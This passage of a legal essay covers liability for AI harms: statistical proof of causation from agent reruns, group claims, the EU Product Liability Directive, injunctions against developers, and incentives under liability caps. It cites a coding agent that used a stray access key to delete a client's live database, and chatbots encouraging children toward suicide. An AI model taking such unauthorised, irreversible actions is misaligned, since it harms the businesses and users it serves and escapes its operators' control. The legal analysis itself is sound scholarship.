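That share is well above the 50% a civil plaintiff has to exceed. The share exceeds 50% whenever the careless design fails more than twice as often as the safer one.

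The 83% is uncertain because, with so few failures, chance alone could produce a large gap between the designs. The true ratio of the two designs' deletion rates could plausibly be from about 1.3 to 27, and at the low end the careless design would account for only about a quarter of the deletions. If the expert ran each design 10,000 times and saw 120 deletions and 20, the range would narrow to between about 3.7 and 9.6, and the careless design would account for 73% of the deletions even at the low end. A court should ask for the larger test, which requires little more than computer time.

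An average can also be wrong for every individual case. These invented figures divide the same 1,000 runs into two kinds of task.

| Task | Deletions, careless design | Deletions, safer design | Share due to the careless design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stray access key is within reach (500 runs) | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Somebody has mislabelled the live database as a test copy (500 runs) | 2 | 2 | 0% |
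| All 1,000 runs | 12 | 2 | 83% |

In the second kind of task, the label misleads the user too, so the user approves the deletion. A plaintiff with a mislabelled database should lose, even though the claim has an 83% chance according to the overall figure. PocketOS's agent had found a stray key, so the rental firm's expert should test that situation and not use the average.

Judges have argued about this kind of inference for decades, mostly in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. In 1995, when *Daubert*, the leading case on expert evidence, returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court required proof that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. New Jersey's supreme court had taken a more flexible view in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), where a widow blamed asbestos for her husband's colon cancer. It held that a doubled risk is only one piece of evidence, so a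 smaller increase may be enough if a doctor can rule out other causes.

Some judges object to relying on bare probability at all. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts. The defendant ran the only licensed bus route on that street, but the state's highest court held that this did not prove the bus was the defendant's. The case has puzzled scholars because testimony from an eyewitness with poor eyesight might have been enough, even though it might well have been less reliable than the evidence about the route.

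The judges' unease has a practical basis. If twelve firms in the position described above each sue separately on the 83% figure, all twelve win, and the developer pays for two deletions it did not cause. If the safer design failed in seven runs out of 1,000 instead of two, the figure would be 42%. All twelve firms would then lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the five deletions it did cause.

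AI evidence has an advantage over the evidence in the drug cases because an expert can give the same agent the same task a thousand times, which no scientist could do with a drug and a pregnant woman. If the reruns closely copy the plaintiff's situation, the results apply to the plaintiff's own case, and the remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in the model. When the company did not record enough to replay the exact session, no better evidence exists, and courts should accept the reruns.

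### Proof for a whole group

Group claims avoid some of this trouble, because a court can sometimes know how many people a defendant harmed without knowing which ones. Suppose 1,200 businesses each lose data worth $60,000, and testing shows that 200 of them would have lost it anyway. The developer caused the other 1,000 losses, which total $60 million. A court could divide that sum equally among all 1,200 businesses, giving each $50,000. The developer would pay for exactly the harm it caused, but the 1,000 businesses it harmed would each get $10,000 too little, and the other 200 would each get $50,000 they were not owed.

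American courts have mostly declined to divide damages in this way without a statute. The nearest precedents are in medicine. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis cut a lung cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. Washington's supreme court let the claim go ahead even though he would probably have died anyway, and some states now award damages in proportion to the lost chance.

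A group must also persuade the judge that its members' claims belong together. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as a class over pay and promotion, largely because thousands of managers had made the decisions separately. Justice Scalia also rejected trying a sample of the claims and extrapolating to the rest, which he called "Trial by Formula". But in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court let workers at a pork plant use a sample to estimate how long they spent putting on protective gear, because the employer had kept no records of that time and each worker could have relied on the same sample in an individual suit.

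Software can make a class action easier. If one hiring program had screened all the Wal-Mart employees, they would have had a common decision to challenge. Chatbots may make class actions harder, because each user has a different conversation. A class claim about how a developer trained its chatbot is therefore more promising than one about what the chatbot told people.

Under *TransUnion*, customers whose flawed agent never deleted anything cannot share in class-action damages in federal court. Many customers have also accepted terms that send disputes to private arbitration, one person at a time. The rental firm signed nothing with the AI companies, so it would probably not have to arbitrate.

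### Europe shifts the burden

The European Union has dealt with some of these problems by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied non-commercially. Liability is strict, but the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

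The directive helps with that proof in several ways:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.
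- Once the claimant has proved a defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant has to show only that what the court is to presume is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and says that a causal link may be complex if proving it would require explaining an AI system's inner workings.

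The last presumption could have helped someone like the user in the medical example, but it is also the vaguest. "Excessively difficult" and "likely" are matters of degree, and the directive sets no numerical threshold for either. "Likely" presumably requires less than ordinary proof, since otherwise the presumption would achieve nothing. Judges in different member states may interpret the word differently until the EU's Court of Justice gives guidance.

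The directive would not help the rental firm, because only natural persons can claim under it. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use for professional purposes. A company sued under the directive can defend itself by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could be powerful in cases about new kinds of AI misbehaviour, although member states may remove it in some circumstances.

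National legislatures have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. If a country is late, its judges must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, but an injured person cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. Delay is a realistic possibility. France adopted its law under the original 1985 directive only in 1998, ten years after the deadline. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to ease negligence claims over AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

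### Two suits over Kent State

A plaintiff who proves their whole case still needs a remedy that a court can give. The two Supreme Court cases about the May 1970 shootings at Kent State University show why money is usually the easier remedy for a court to give.

In October 1970, student leaders at Kent State asked a federal court for orders against Ohio's governor and the commanders of its National Guard. By the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), only one issue remained, which was whether the Guard's training, weapons and orders made deaths inevitable when milder force would have restored order. None of the named students was still enrolled. The Guard had adopted new rules on force, and the students' lawyer did not object to them. He wanted the court to make the rules permanent and monitor whether the Guard obeyed them.

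The Court refused by five votes to four. The four dissenters would have dismissed the case as moot, so no Justice voted to let it continue. Chief Justice Warren Burger relied partly on the clause of the Constitution that gives Congress power over the militia. He also thought a trial judge should not choose among methods of military training, even "in the unlikely event that he possessed requisite technical competence". But the Court said it was not ruling out damages, or an injunction against specific unlawful conduct.

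The families of three students who had died sued for damages totaling $11 million, according to Judge Weick, who ruled against them in the federal appeals court. The Supreme Court reversed his ruling without dissent in *Scheuer v. Rhodes* (1974). Burger, who also wrote this opinion, held that the governor and his officers did not have absolute immunity and that the trial judge had dismissed the suits too early, before the families could offer evidence. He did not discuss manageable standards, so a lawyer in an AI case could not quote the opinion on that point.

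Damages were also hard to win. A jury found for the officials in 1975, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because someone had threatened a juror. In 1979, Ohio settled with the families and the wounded students for $675,000 and a statement of regret.

### Ordering a company to change its model

Burger's doubts in *Gilligan* about courts' technical competence apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, but his constitutional reasoning does not, because the Constitution does not put Congress in charge of training AI models. A federal injunction must also describe in reasonable detail what the defendant has to do. An order to make the system ask the user before any irreversible deletion meets that requirement, but an order to "retrain the model to act responsibly" is too vague for the company ever to be sure it had obeyed. Retraining might also make the model worse at something else.

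Courts can supervise software companies with help from technical experts. Under the judgment that ended the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a committee of three such experts monitored the company's compliance for years. Fallon, citing the legal scholar Abram Chayes, notes that judges in constitutional cases often choose among many possible remedies with broad effects. A court therefore has no reason to refuse a case just because there are many ways to fix a coding agent. It could set the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised deletions, and let the developer decide how to achieve it. Testing would have to continue as the model changed.

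The rental firm might not be able to seek such an order in federal court. In *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a man during a traffic stop. According to *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, the Court held that his past injury might support a claim for damages but did not give him standing to seek an injunction, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. If PocketOS had stopped using the agent, the firm would be in the same position. A customer who still depended on a business that used the agent would have a better case.

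Even a plaintiff with standing must persuade the judge that money would be inadequate and that the order would not harm the public interest. Money is usually adequate for lost bookings, but not when a chatbot encourages children to kill themselves. A narrow order in that case, such as one requiring the chatbot to end such conversations and show a crisis line, would burden other users very little.

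### The cost of knowing

Damages are supposed to encourage care, but they can also discourage developers from testing for dangers. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the test report may help a plaintiff prove causation. It also proves that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead a jury to add punitive damages. Makers of drugs and cars have the same incentive not to test, but regulators require them to test and disclose. AI developers have no comparable regulator, as Ramakrishnan points out.

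Ignorance is not a complete defence, since a company can be liable for what it should have known. This rule works well for familiar dangers, but a plaintiff would find it very hard to show that a reasonable company would have looked for a danger that nobody had yet imagined.

Strict liability would still give a developer a reason not to produce evidence that its model had caused the harm. The reason would be stronger than under negligence, because that evidence could be enough to make the developer pay. Ramakrishnan suggests instead that legislators increase damages when a developer has failed to look for and disclose the harm it caused, or has not hired independent investigators. Another suggestion is to make directors personally liable if the company causes a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that a comparable developer used. This would give courts an unusually clear baseline,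 but developers might hesitate to adopt a new precaution if they expected the rest of the industry to press them not to raise the standard.

### Losses larger than the company

A court cannot make a company pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. Without safety measures, the chance of disaster is 2%, and the developer can choose among three safety programmes.

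| Programme | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss from liability | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

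The comprehensive programme is easily the best for society. But under strict liability the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so the basic programme costs it the least.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives because a careful developer can escape liability. On these figures, whether it does depends on where the jury sets the standard of care. If the advanced programme counts as reasonable care, the developer will buy it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, requires the comprehensive programme, because the extra $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. A jury that applied the formula correctly would find any developer that spent less negligent. The developer would then have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would do better to buy the basic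 programme and risk being held liable.

The figures leave out reputation, and executives may care about their company's survival for reasons beyond the value of its assets. Compulsory insurance would help up to the policy limit, if insurers were willing to sell it. Otherwise, victims of the largest disasters would recover only a small part of their losses, even under a clear legal standard. In the example, $5 billion would cover 2.5% of their losses.

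The threat of bankruptcy can also make a company more dangerous after an accident. A trial may take years, and Ramakrishnan warns that a developer expecting a ruinous verdict might rush out a riskier model to try to earn enough to survive. A company that already expects to lose everything has little reason to worry that a jury could later hold that decision against it.
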